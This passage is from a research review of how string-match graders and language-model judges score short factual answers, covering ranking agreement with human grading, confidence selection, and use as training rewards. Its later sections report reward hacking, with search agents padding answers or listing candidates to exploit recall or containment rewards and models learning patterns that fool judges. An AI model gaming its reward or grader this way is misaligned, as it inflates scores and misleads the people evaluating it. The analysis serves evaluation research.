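The contest suited this method. It limited responses to 50 or 250 bytes, so no system could gain matches by writing long responses. Breck and colleagues say that ignoring extra words is justified only if responses are roughly the same length. Their annotator also consulted the systems' responses when writing the gold answers, so these probably covered many of the systems' wordings.

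Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, found weaker agreement in later contests. By then a response needed both an answer and a document that supported it. After each contest, the organisers released answer patterns and a list of documents known to support the answers. Researchers used these to compute a lenient score, which checks only the answer string, and a strict score, which also requires a listed document. The table shows the tau between the ranking each score produces and the official ranking.

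| Contest | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2002 | 0.820 | 0.817 |
| TREC 2003 | 0.807 | 0.883 |

The strict score reversed the order of 192 of the 2,211 pairs in 2002. In 38 of those, the official accuracies differed by more than five points, the margin an earlier analysis had treated as large enough for a confident comparison.

The lenient score particularly helped systems that found an answer on the web and then searched the contest's documents for support. One such system found no support for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. Lin estimates that a score based on strings alone could inflate such a system's accuracy by as much as a third. Systems that took their answers directly from the documents gained less from this error, so it could change how the systems rank.

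Lin also simulated the arrival of a new system by removing one team's contributions from the document list and rescoring its responses. The top entry in TREC 2003 fell from 64.9% to 44.6%, which would have put it seventh. The answer patterns stayed the same, so the drop came from gaps in the document list, not in the aliases. But an alias list built from earlier systems' answers can have the same weakness.

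Comparing two new systems with each other was no more reliable. When Lin removed both teams' documents, the strict score reversed the order of 245 of the 2,775 pairs from 2003, including one pair whose official accuracies differed by 26 points.

### Nine models that answered briefly

The best modern evidence for containment comes from Thakur and colleagues, who had people grade nine models on the same 400 TriviaQA questions. Containment agreed only moderately with people on individual answers, with a Scott's $\pi$ of 0.64, compared with 0.88 for the best judges. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. The Spearman rank correlation, for which 1 again means identical order, was 0.99 when averaged over five random selections of six models.

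The full scores show what that correlation hides. All figures are percentages.

| Model | People | Containment | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 70.00 | 58.25 |
| Llama-2 70B base | 83.75 | 68.00 | 63.75 |
| Llama-2 13B base | 72.75 | 60.00 | 56.00 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 72.25 | 59.50 | 36.25 |
| Mistral 7B base | 71.75 | 57.25 | 59.50 |
| Llama-2 7B base | 62.50 | 50.75 | 46.75 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 60.75 | 44.00 | 20.25 |
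| Llama-2 13B chat | 56.50 | 46.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 56.00 | 39.00 | 24.00 |

Containment reverses the human ranking in one of the 36 pairs of models. People scored Mistral 7B instruct 4.25 points above Llama-2 13B chat, while containment scored it 2.25 points below. Judges based on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B also reverse this pair, and each reverses another pair that people scored half a point apart. On this evidence, an evaluator who only needs to know which model ranks higher gains nothing by using either judge instead of containment.

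One of Mistral 7B base's scores must be wrong, because its EM score is higher than its containment score, which is impossible if both graders use the same aliases and cleaning. Correcting the error could move the model up by a place or two, but human graders scored it within a point of the two models above it.

Containment lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 21.5 points but Llama-2 13B chat's by only 10.25. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the runner-up shrank from 7.75 points to 2, or eight questions. The ranking stayed the same largely because the models' scores were so far apart, with 35.5 points between the best and the worst.

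EM did much worse, ranking GPT-4 Turbo third and giving Llama-2 13B chat credit for only one answer out of 400. It also exaggerated the gap between base models and the chat models built from them. People scored the base model higher in all four pairs, by 6.5 to 16.25 points. Containment gave similar leads of 8.5 to 13.75 points, but EM gave leads of 22.75 to 55.75. Someone who saw only the EM scores would have wrongly concluded that chat training had destroyed much of the models' knowledge.

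### Systems that write differently

Kamalloo and colleagues regraded answers from 12 systems by hand and found a tau of only 0.23 between the human ranking and EM's, and 0.37 for token F1. In their published scores, EM reversed 24 of the 66 pairs of systems, and 17 of those pairs involved one of the two versions of InstructGPT. People ranked the few-shot version first, while EM ranked it eleventh. Among the ten retrieval systems alone, EM's tau was about 0.65. Most of those systems used FiD or a similar reader, so they wrote their answers in much the same way.

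Model-based graders also had trouble with InstructGPT. BEM's ranking had a tau of 0.70 with the human ranking, and the ranking by a judge based on InstructGPT had a tau of 0.75. The judge put zero-shot InstructGPT first, nine points ahead of the few-shot version, whereas people had put the few-shot version four points ahead. The zero-shot version tended to write long statements with extra claims. People rejected 86 of its answers, 47 of which contained claims that the annotators could not trace to a source. The judge accepted 30 of those 47, while a GPT-4 judge accepted nine. A judge can therefore favour a wordy model too, though for a different reason than containment does.

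The EVOUNA scores from Wang and colleagues are more favourable to string matching. The string score in the table below is EM for FiD and containment for the other systems.

| System | Natural Questions: people | String score | Points lost | TriviaQA: people | String score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 65.4% | 14.5 | 89.6% | 81.6% | 8.0 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 17.0 | 90.2% | 82.1% | 8.1 |
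| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 57.9% | 15.1 | 84.5% | 76.7% | 7.8 |
| FiD | 68.9% | 59.2% | 9.7 | 81.5% | 73.5% | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 14.8 | 78.4% | 71.0% | 7.4 |

On TriviaQA, string matching gave scores 7.4 to 8.1 points lower than human grading but ranked the models in the same order. On Natural Questions, the scores were 9.7 to 17 points lower, and one pair switched places, with FiD moving above ChatGPT-3.5. FiD was graded by exact match and the four language models by containment. Grading FiD by containment too would not have restored the human ranking, because containment can't give a lower score than exact match. FiD lost the fewest points even though exact match is stricter, probably because it had learned the wording of the dataset's answers in training. Containment ranked the four language models in the same order as human grading on both question sets.

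The judge in that study, based on GPT-3.5, ordered six of the ten pairs of systems on Natural Questions differently from people. It ranked Bing Chat last, while people ranked it first. The judge is obsolete, but its failure shows that grading with a language model doesn't guarantee a better ranking than string matching if the model misgrades answers written in one system's style.

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of their graders ranked the systems as people did, but in their own TriviaQA figures, string matching produced the same ranking as people. For Natural Questions, the paper prints two conflicting sets of human scores. The set not used above would raise the number of reversed pairs from one to three, but it can't be right. It gives GPT-3.5 70.3%, which is 19.6 points above its string-match score, yet people and string matching disagreed on only 15.2% of that model's answers.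 The gap between two scores can't exceed the share of answers on which the graders disagree.

### How large a lead has to be

The evidence looks less contradictory when sorted by how much the grader's error varies across systems. The third column below shows how far each grader's scores fell below human scores, from the least to the most affected system.

| Systems | Grader | Points lost | Pairs reversed |
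|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five on TriviaQA | Containment (EM for FiD) | 7.4–8.1 | 0 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues, five on Natural Questions | Containment (EM for FiD) | 9.7–17.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Thakur and colleagues, nine on TriviaQA | Containment | 10.3–21.5 | 1 of 36 |
| Thakur and colleagues, nine on TriviaQA | EM | 12.3–56.3 | 7 of 36 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, ten retrieval systems | EM | 12.9–22.3 | 7 of 45 |
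| Kamalloo and colleagues, all 12 systems | EM | 12.9–58.8 | 24 of 66 |

In each comparison, the grader can favour one system over another by at most the width of the range. The grader alone could produce a lead of at most 0.7 points on TriviaQA in EVOUNA, and containment could produce one of about 11 points among Thakur and colleagues' nine models.

The number of reversed pairs also depends on how close the systems are. EM's error varied about as much across the ten retrieval systems as containment's did across the nine models, but EM reversed more pairs because all ten systems were within about 14 points of each other. A high rank correlation across a wide mix of weak and strong models is therefore little evidence that string matching ranks the two best ones correctly.

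Suppose two models are right 72% and 70% of the time, and containment has the EVOUNA error rates for both. The better model then leads by 1.3 points under containment. That lead disappears if containment rejects 30.2% of the better model's right answers instead of 28.4%. Measuring this 1.8-point difference with a 95% margin of error no larger than the difference itself would take about 4,700 labelled right answers from each model. Few evaluators can label that many, so a two-point lead under containment is weak evidence that one model is better unless the models write in very similar ways.

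Reading only the questions on which the two models got different marks takes less work, but it misses cases where one model gave a right answer in an unlisted wording and the other gave a wrong answer. String matching fails both, so nobody reads their answers. An evaluator should also check a sample of the questions that both models failed.

### Choosing a confidence rule

Researchers also use correctness labels to decide how much to trust a model's stated confidence, and grading errors can reverse that decision even for a single model. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* studied this by changing the labels while keeping the answers and confidence values fixed.

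A model can state the probability that its answer is right, and a researcher can use that number directly or adjust it first. A Platt map adjusts it with a fitted S-shaped curve, and an isotonic map uses a fitted step function that never decreases. Another option is to give every answer the same confidence. Researchers usually choose between these rules by Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence and a label that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

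In the pilot, the researchers used EM labels to fit the maps and to choose the best rule for each model-dataset pair. They then tested the chosen rules on 141 new answers that people had labelled right or wrong. The rules beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when judged by EM, but were 0.103 points worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when judged by people.

The reversal occurs because EM accepted 67 of the 141 answers, while people accepted 115. A rule fitted to EM's labels predicts how often EM accepts an answer, so its confidence is too low. If a system withheld every answer with a confidence below 0.8, using the chosen rules instead of raw confidence would make it withhold 57.4 more right answers per 100, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

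The paper derives exactly how much each grading error matters. Let two rules give an answer the confidences $p_a$ and $p_b$. For a label $\ell$, the difference between their squared errors is

$$(p_a-\ell)^2 - (p_b-\ell)^2 = p_a^2 - p_b^2 - 2\ell(p_a-p_b).$$

The label appears only in the last term. Replacing the human label $Y$ with the grader's label $s$ therefore changes the difference by

$$-2(p_a-p_b)(s-Y),$$

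and the change in the Brier comparison is the average of this quantity over all answers. Take a right answer to which the isotonic map gives a confidence of 0.72 and the raw rule gives 1.00. If EM marks it wrong, then $s-Y=-1$ and the change is $-0.56$. Since lower scores are better, the error favours the isotonic map.

A grading error doesn't affect the comparison if the two rules are equally confident in the answer. Errors do the most harm when they all go in one direction and fall on answers where one rule is consistently less confident. In the pilot, EM erred only by rejecting right answers, so each error favoured the less confident rule. A grader's overall error rate can't reveal this bias because it doesn't show which answers were misgraded.

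Containment made fewer errors than EM but still led to the same wrong choice. When the researchers compared four rules on 193 labelled pilot answers, the isotonic map scored best under containment, as it had under EM. By the human labels, the map's Brier score was 0.075 worse than that of raw confidence. Raw confidence scored best under all three language-model judges, as it did under the human labels.

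The effect was weaker in a repeat of the experiment with 255 new questions. The rule selected with EM scored 0.121 points better than raw confidence under EM and 0.017 points worse under the human labels, but the 95% interval for the human-label difference ran from 0.031 points better to 0.060 points worse. The judges did no better than containment this time, since every existing grader led to a rule that scored below raw confidence under the human labels. In a third test, on EVOUNA answers, selecting with containment or the judges lost only 0.002 points, while selecting with EM or token F1 lost 0.042. EM can clearly mislead this kind of selection, but how often containment does so in practice is still uncertain.

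### Comparing measures of uncertainty

A similar problem affects research on detecting wrong answers. An uncertainty measure gives each answer a number that should be higher the more likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers often score these measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

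Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when grading errors change the ranking of these measures. Let $u$ be the share of accepted answers that are really right, and $v$ the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty values, their result simplifies to

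$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (u+v-1)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Every measure's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order stays the same as long as $u+v$ is greater than 1. For a model with 70% accuracy, graded by containment at the EVOUNA error rates, $u$ is 96.6% and $v$ is 58.7%. A measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.67.

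The order can change if the same property of an answer affects both the grader's errors and the uncertainty measure. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length affects both. One common uncertainty measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers generally look more uncertain. Token F1 and ROUGE-L F1, a word-overlap score that accounts for word order, also penalize length. When a long correct answer gets a low overlap score, the grader marks it wrong, and the uncertainty measure appears to have detected an error.

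The researchers compared eight uncertainty measures, using four models, four datasets and seven ways of grading. The ranking of the measures changed with the grader. As a check, they treated answer length as an uncertainty measure. It was competitive when the labels came from graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when the labels came from language-model judges.

Containment doesn't have this bias in the same form. The study's closest grader to containment was ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer if it includes every word of the gold answer in the right order, even with other words in between. Its formula doesn't depend on the answer's length. On 450 human-labelled answers, it agreed with the labels better than the other word-overlap graders did, but less well than the two language-model judges. ROUGE-L recall and the two judges ranked the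 uncertainty measures fairly similarly.

That result comes from a test whose prompt asked for one brief sentence. With longer answers, accidental matches could make containment depend on length too. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model can exploit recall by listing several answers, and they recommend using judges where possible.

Unusual wording may be a more serious problem for containment than length is. Santilli and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that rare words could make a model appear more uncertain and also reduce the overlap with the gold answer. A correct answer in an unlisted wording would then have high uncertainty and be marked wrong, which would count in the uncertainty measure's favor. A similar problem can arise with judges if one model supplies both the uncertainty values and the grades, because the same misunderstanding can affect both and make the measure look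 better than it is.

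## What happens when models are trained on a string match

Graders can measure models and also supply the rewards used to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Answers that the grader accepts by mistake also become more likely, so a grading error that is rare in an evaluation can become common during training.

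A toy model illustrates how quickly listing could spread. Suppose one response in 1,000 lists several candidate answers, and lists earn enough extra reward that each update multiplies their odds by 1.05. Lists then make up half of all responses after about 142 updates and 95% after 200. An audit of 200 responses before training would have had an 82% chance of finding no lists. The growth rate is invented, but training runs of this length are realistic, since two of the experiments below ran for 200 and 320 steps.

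### What each reward pays for a list

Suppose a model is asked where someone was born and assigns probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15% and 10% to four places with one-word names. The table shows its average reward if it names one or more of them, starting with the most likely.

| Places named | Containment | Token F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
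| 4 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |

Each extra name raises the reward under containment, while any list scores zero under EM. Token F1 weakens the incentive to list names but doesn't remove it. A response that lists $k$ one-word names, including the right place, scores $2/(k+1)$. If two names include the right place 65% of the time, listing both scores $0.65 \times 2/3 = 0.43$ on average.

Let $S_k$ be the total probability of the first $k$ names. Under F1, adding the next name pays when its probability satisfies

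$$p_{k+1} > \frac{S_k}{k+1}.$$

A second name therefore raises the average F1 whenever it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. If there are only two possible places and they are equally likely, naming both gives an average of 0.67 and naming one gives 0.50. Adding "or" lowers the average in the example from 0.43 to 0.33, because "York, Leeds" has two words after normalisation and "York or Leeds" has three. A model trained on F1 might learn to list two names without the "or".

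### Padding and listing in search agents

The clearest examples come from search agents, language models that can look things up before they answer. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained such agents with a second language model in place of the search engine. In preliminary experiments, they used what they call exact match as the reward. The agent often wrote very long answers, which they attribute to its trying to include the right one, so they switched to token F1.

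Strict EM can't reward that behaviour, because a single extra word reduces a full reward to zero. So although the paper defines EM strictly when describing its benchmark scores, the early reward was probably containment or some other loose check called exact match. This is an inference from the agent's behaviour, and the paper doesn't state it.

*MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for a search agent built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The first was word recall, the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the agent's answer. For a one-word gold answer, this is the same as whole-word containment. The agent trained on word recall learned to add a lot of irrelevant information, and it scored well below the agents trained on the other rewards when a language model judged the answers.

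The reward depended only on the final answer extracted from the response, but this didn't prevent the padding, because the agent could put the extra text inside the answer.

The second reward subtracted a penalty for length. If $|r|$ is the length of the extracted answer and $|a|$ that of the gold answer, the reward was

$$\text{recall} - 0.2\,\min\left(\max\left(\log_2\frac{|r|}{8|a|},\,0\right),\,4\right).$$

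Answers up to eight times as long as the gold answer receive no penalty. Each doubling beyond that adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. The penalty made answers much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the agent could still exploit the reward by listing candidate answers within the limit.

Four one-word places are about four times as long as the gold answer, which is within the free allowance, so the full list in the example above still scores 0.90. To make naming one place the better choice, the formula would need a steeper penalty as well as no free allowance. With only the 8 replaced by 1, a list of all four places loses 0.40 and scores 0.50 on average, still more than the 0.40 for naming one.

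For the third reward, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave each answer a 0 or 1 for whether it agreed with the gold answer. The agent trained on this reward did best, with reported gains of 34.71 over word recall and 19.48 over the penalised version. A Qwen judge of the same size also scored the comparison, which favours that agent. But padding and listing were visible in the other two agents' answers, so shared bias is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

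### Cheap judges as rewards

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared a judge with token F1 more carefully. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the live web, using questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They changed only the reward, from F1 to a verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the agents' answers to 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks.

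The judge reward gave substantially better results, averaged over three training runs. Its exact contribution is harder to determine because the paper's final figures combine four changes. The agent trained on F1 answered 61.4% of the questions correctly, and the final agent answered 71.1%. More forgiving error handling at test time accounts for about 1.2 points of the gain. The judge reward, better training data and a different training algorithm together account for the other 8.5.

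Some of the F1 scores that Wan and colleagues collected suggest why it made a poor reward.

| Gold answer | Response | Right? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | no | 0.67 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| 56000 | 56,000 | yes | 0 |
| the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0 |

An agent that knows the month and year of a birth can guess the day and still get two-thirds of the reward. Finding the right day adds only the remaining third, however many searches it takes. The third row is odd because the paper's F1 is supposed to remove punctuation, and without the comma the two numbers would match. The code probably replaces the comma with a space, and small details like this become part of the training signal.

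As in the Qwen comparison, the agent may have just learned to produce answers that Gemini models score highly, because the researchers used two Gemini models for training and testing. This seems less likely because the agent's performance didn't clearly change when they took the rewards from GPT-5 Nano instead.

The two Gemini judges agreed on 1,148 of the 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues read the other 28 and found that the cheap judge had misgraded 15, including four wrong answers it had accepted. They conclude that very inexpensive judges may be good enough for this task. This check misses answers that both judges misgraded, but the researchers also read 100 random verdicts from the stronger judge and report strong agreement.

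String overlap is a weaker reward for longer answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* describes PrefBERT, a small grader trained on quality ratings of long responses. Human evaluators preferred responses from models trained on PrefBERT's scores to responses from models trained on ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, or BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word representations. Long responses like these have no single gold string to match, so the result is weak evidence about short factual questions.

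### Judges that models learn to fool

A judge can grade stored answers accurately and still fail as a reward. Huang and colleagues found that judges recognized more correct mathematical answers than rules did. But during training, the model learned to produce patterns that led the judge to accept wrong answers, which inflated the model's rewards. Fine-tuned judges were especially vulnerable.

A judge's average error rate doesn't protect against this. Take the model that is 40% sure of its best guess, and give the judge the error rates of the binary judge in the fact-checked EVOUNA sample. An honest answer then earns

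$$0.40 \times 0.802 + 0.60 \times 0.027 = 0.34.$$

Any trick that the judge accepts more than 34% of the time earns more reward than answering normally. The trick may not appear in the audited sample, as with the bare "Sure" that some older judges accepted. The 2.7% false-positive rate was measured on ordinary wrong answers, but training rewards the model for finding unusual ones that the judge accepts.

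An evaluator who uses containment knows in advance what the exploit will be and can watch for lists of candidate answers, whereas someone has to read the responses to find out how a model exploits a judge. This advantage of string matching is real but modest, because containment's exploit is so easy to find that a model will almost certainly find it.

### Rewards for mentioning the right things

Replacing the string match with a language model grader doesn't help if the reward still counts only what a response includes. Researchers who train models on open-ended tasks often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. The usual reward is the weighted share of points covered, which is a form of recall. In *EAT YOUR PRECISION*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that this reward has the same weakness as word recall. Coverage rose quickly, but the responses also grew longer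 and contained more unnecessary and false statements.

Their remedy adds a precision term. A language model splits the response into units of about a sentence each and decides which are both necessary and factually correct. If $P$ is the share of units that pass and $R$ is the rubric coverage, the reward is

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much weight coverage gets. With $\beta = 1$ this is the same harmonic mean as in token F1, computed over sentences and rubric points instead of words. To discourage repetition, each rubric point has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it must share.

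Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with each reward and had GPT-5.4 compare the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. The model trained on coverage alone won 10.6% of the comparisons, so in the judge's view training had made its answers worse. The model trained with the precision term added won 68.0%, covered about as much of the rubric, and wrote responses 2.6 times shorter. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, adding the precision term raised the win rate from 22.1% to 74.1%.

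A related experiment used string matches for part of the reward. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that require following a chain of facts through about 128,000 tokens of documents. A language-model judge decided whether the final answer was right. A second reward measured how many of the names along the chain, which they call gold entities, appeared anywhere in the response. To discourage models from listing names found in the documents, they gave this second reward only when the final answer was right.

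The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on five benchmarks of long-document reasoning.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.3 |
| Right final answer only | 53.7 |
| Final answer, plus entities in every response | 57.1 |
| Final answer, plus entities in right responses only | 59.0 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to rewarding entities in wrong responses, which they say pushes the model towards listing names that look like gold ones. That is plausible, but the model in the third row also had a lower entity score during training, which is surprising if it had learned to list names. The explanation may still be right if the model was listing the wrong names, but the benchmark scores alone don't establish it.

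The experiment is also evidence for using string matches as rewards. Even the version that rewarded names in wrong responses scored 3.4 points higher than the judge's verdict alone. The string match rewarded the steps towards an answer, which the verdict did not, and the verdict limited what a model could gain by exploiting the match.

Responses still gradually grew longer. Around step 120, many reached the 32,000-token limit before giving a final answer and so earned no reward. Training then made responses shorter again. The limit acted as a crude length penalty here only because a response cut off before its final answer earned nothing.

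### The case for exact match

Exact match on a short extracted answer avoids the listing problem, and no phrase can make it accept a wrong answer. Wan and colleagues say that a few search agents have been trained on it, though F1 is more common.

String matching rejects right answers in unlisted wordings, but this may do less harm in training than in measurement. Many training algorithms compare each response with the others to the same question, and if all of them get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that question. A missing alias that makes every right answer fail therefore wastes the question but doesn't teach the model a bad habit. If only some right answers fail, the model learns to prefer the wording of the references, which is often harmless. A false positive that only some responses trigger is worse, because training then favours those responses over honest ones.

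This argument for EM is an inference from how the algorithms work, and it is limited by the quality of the gold answers. If a gold answer is wrong, EM rewards the error, as does any judge that follows the reference. Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find unclear questions and incomplete or wrong references in their training data, and dropped 62% of their original questions as a result. In their test data, the same filter flagged a question that asked where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot and accepted only Koh Phi Phi, although the crew also filmed elsewhere in the country. The filter may have been too strict, but even if only half of the dropped questions were faulty, training on them would have produced many bad rewards.

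Selecting questions by difficulty can concentrate the grader's errors. Wan and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question and, for their harder dataset, kept questions with a success rate of 2.5–10%. If someone did this using containment as the grader, with the 5.8% false-positive rate it had on EVOUNA, a question the model never answered correctly would show a success rate of about 5.8%. The question would stay in the training set, and every reward for it would be a mistake.

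Neither EM nor containment gives a model any reason to admit that it doesn't know. "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess might earn something. A trainer can subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers, and then a guess with probability $p$ of being right pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the 40% guess loses 0.20 on average under EM, so the model scores better by abstaining. Under containment, the same penalty backfires because it discourages the honest guess but barely lowers the average reward for naming all four places, which is still $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$.

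### Benchmark scores after training

The experiments above show how a model's answers change during training. Their implications for its scores on other benchmarks are mostly inference, but the direction is fairly clear. If a benchmark uses the same kind of string match as the reward, the score can rise because the model has learned to suit the grader.

Error rates measured before training won't correct for this. Suppose training has taught the model in the birthplace example to name all four places every time. It scores 90% by containment, although its best guess is right only 40% of the time. Putting the 90% into the correction formula with containment's EVOUNA error rates gives an estimated true accuracy of 128%. That figure is obviously wrong because it is above 100%, but a model that lists several answers only when it is unsure would produce a wrong figure that looks believable.

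Training on EM or F1 can also raise scores more benignly, by teaching the model to answer briefly and in the style of the references. Sun and colleagues report that the base version of Qwen-2.5-3B averaged 8.8% EM on seven question sets before training and 34.5% afterwards. The instruction-tuned version, given retrieved passages, averaged 25.1% without this training. The two set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the rise came from learning to follow the format and use search results, and less from better reasoning. EM can't separate these effects, but regrading the answers with a judge that accepts any correct wording would show how much of the gain remains.

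Testing an F1-trained model by EM, as Sun and colleagues did, can also err in the other direction, by underrating the model. If the model has learned from F1 training to name two places, its answer scores zero on EM even when its first choice was right.

The main benchmark table of Wu and colleagues reports word recall, the measure that their own agent exploited when rewarded for it. The models in that table were trained on a judge's marks or on worked examples, so they had no direct incentive to pad their answers, and their scores may be fair. But a competing model trained on word recall could score higher in the same table while giving worse answers.

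An evaluator can look for such effects without knowing how a model was trained. Grading the same stored answers by both containment and EM takes seconds. If the gap between the two scores widens from one version of a model to the next, the newer version is putting more text around the gold string. That text may be an explanation or a list of guesses, so someone still has to read a sample. If the trainer has kept checkpoints, comparing early and late answers to the same questions makes behavior learned in training much easier to spot.
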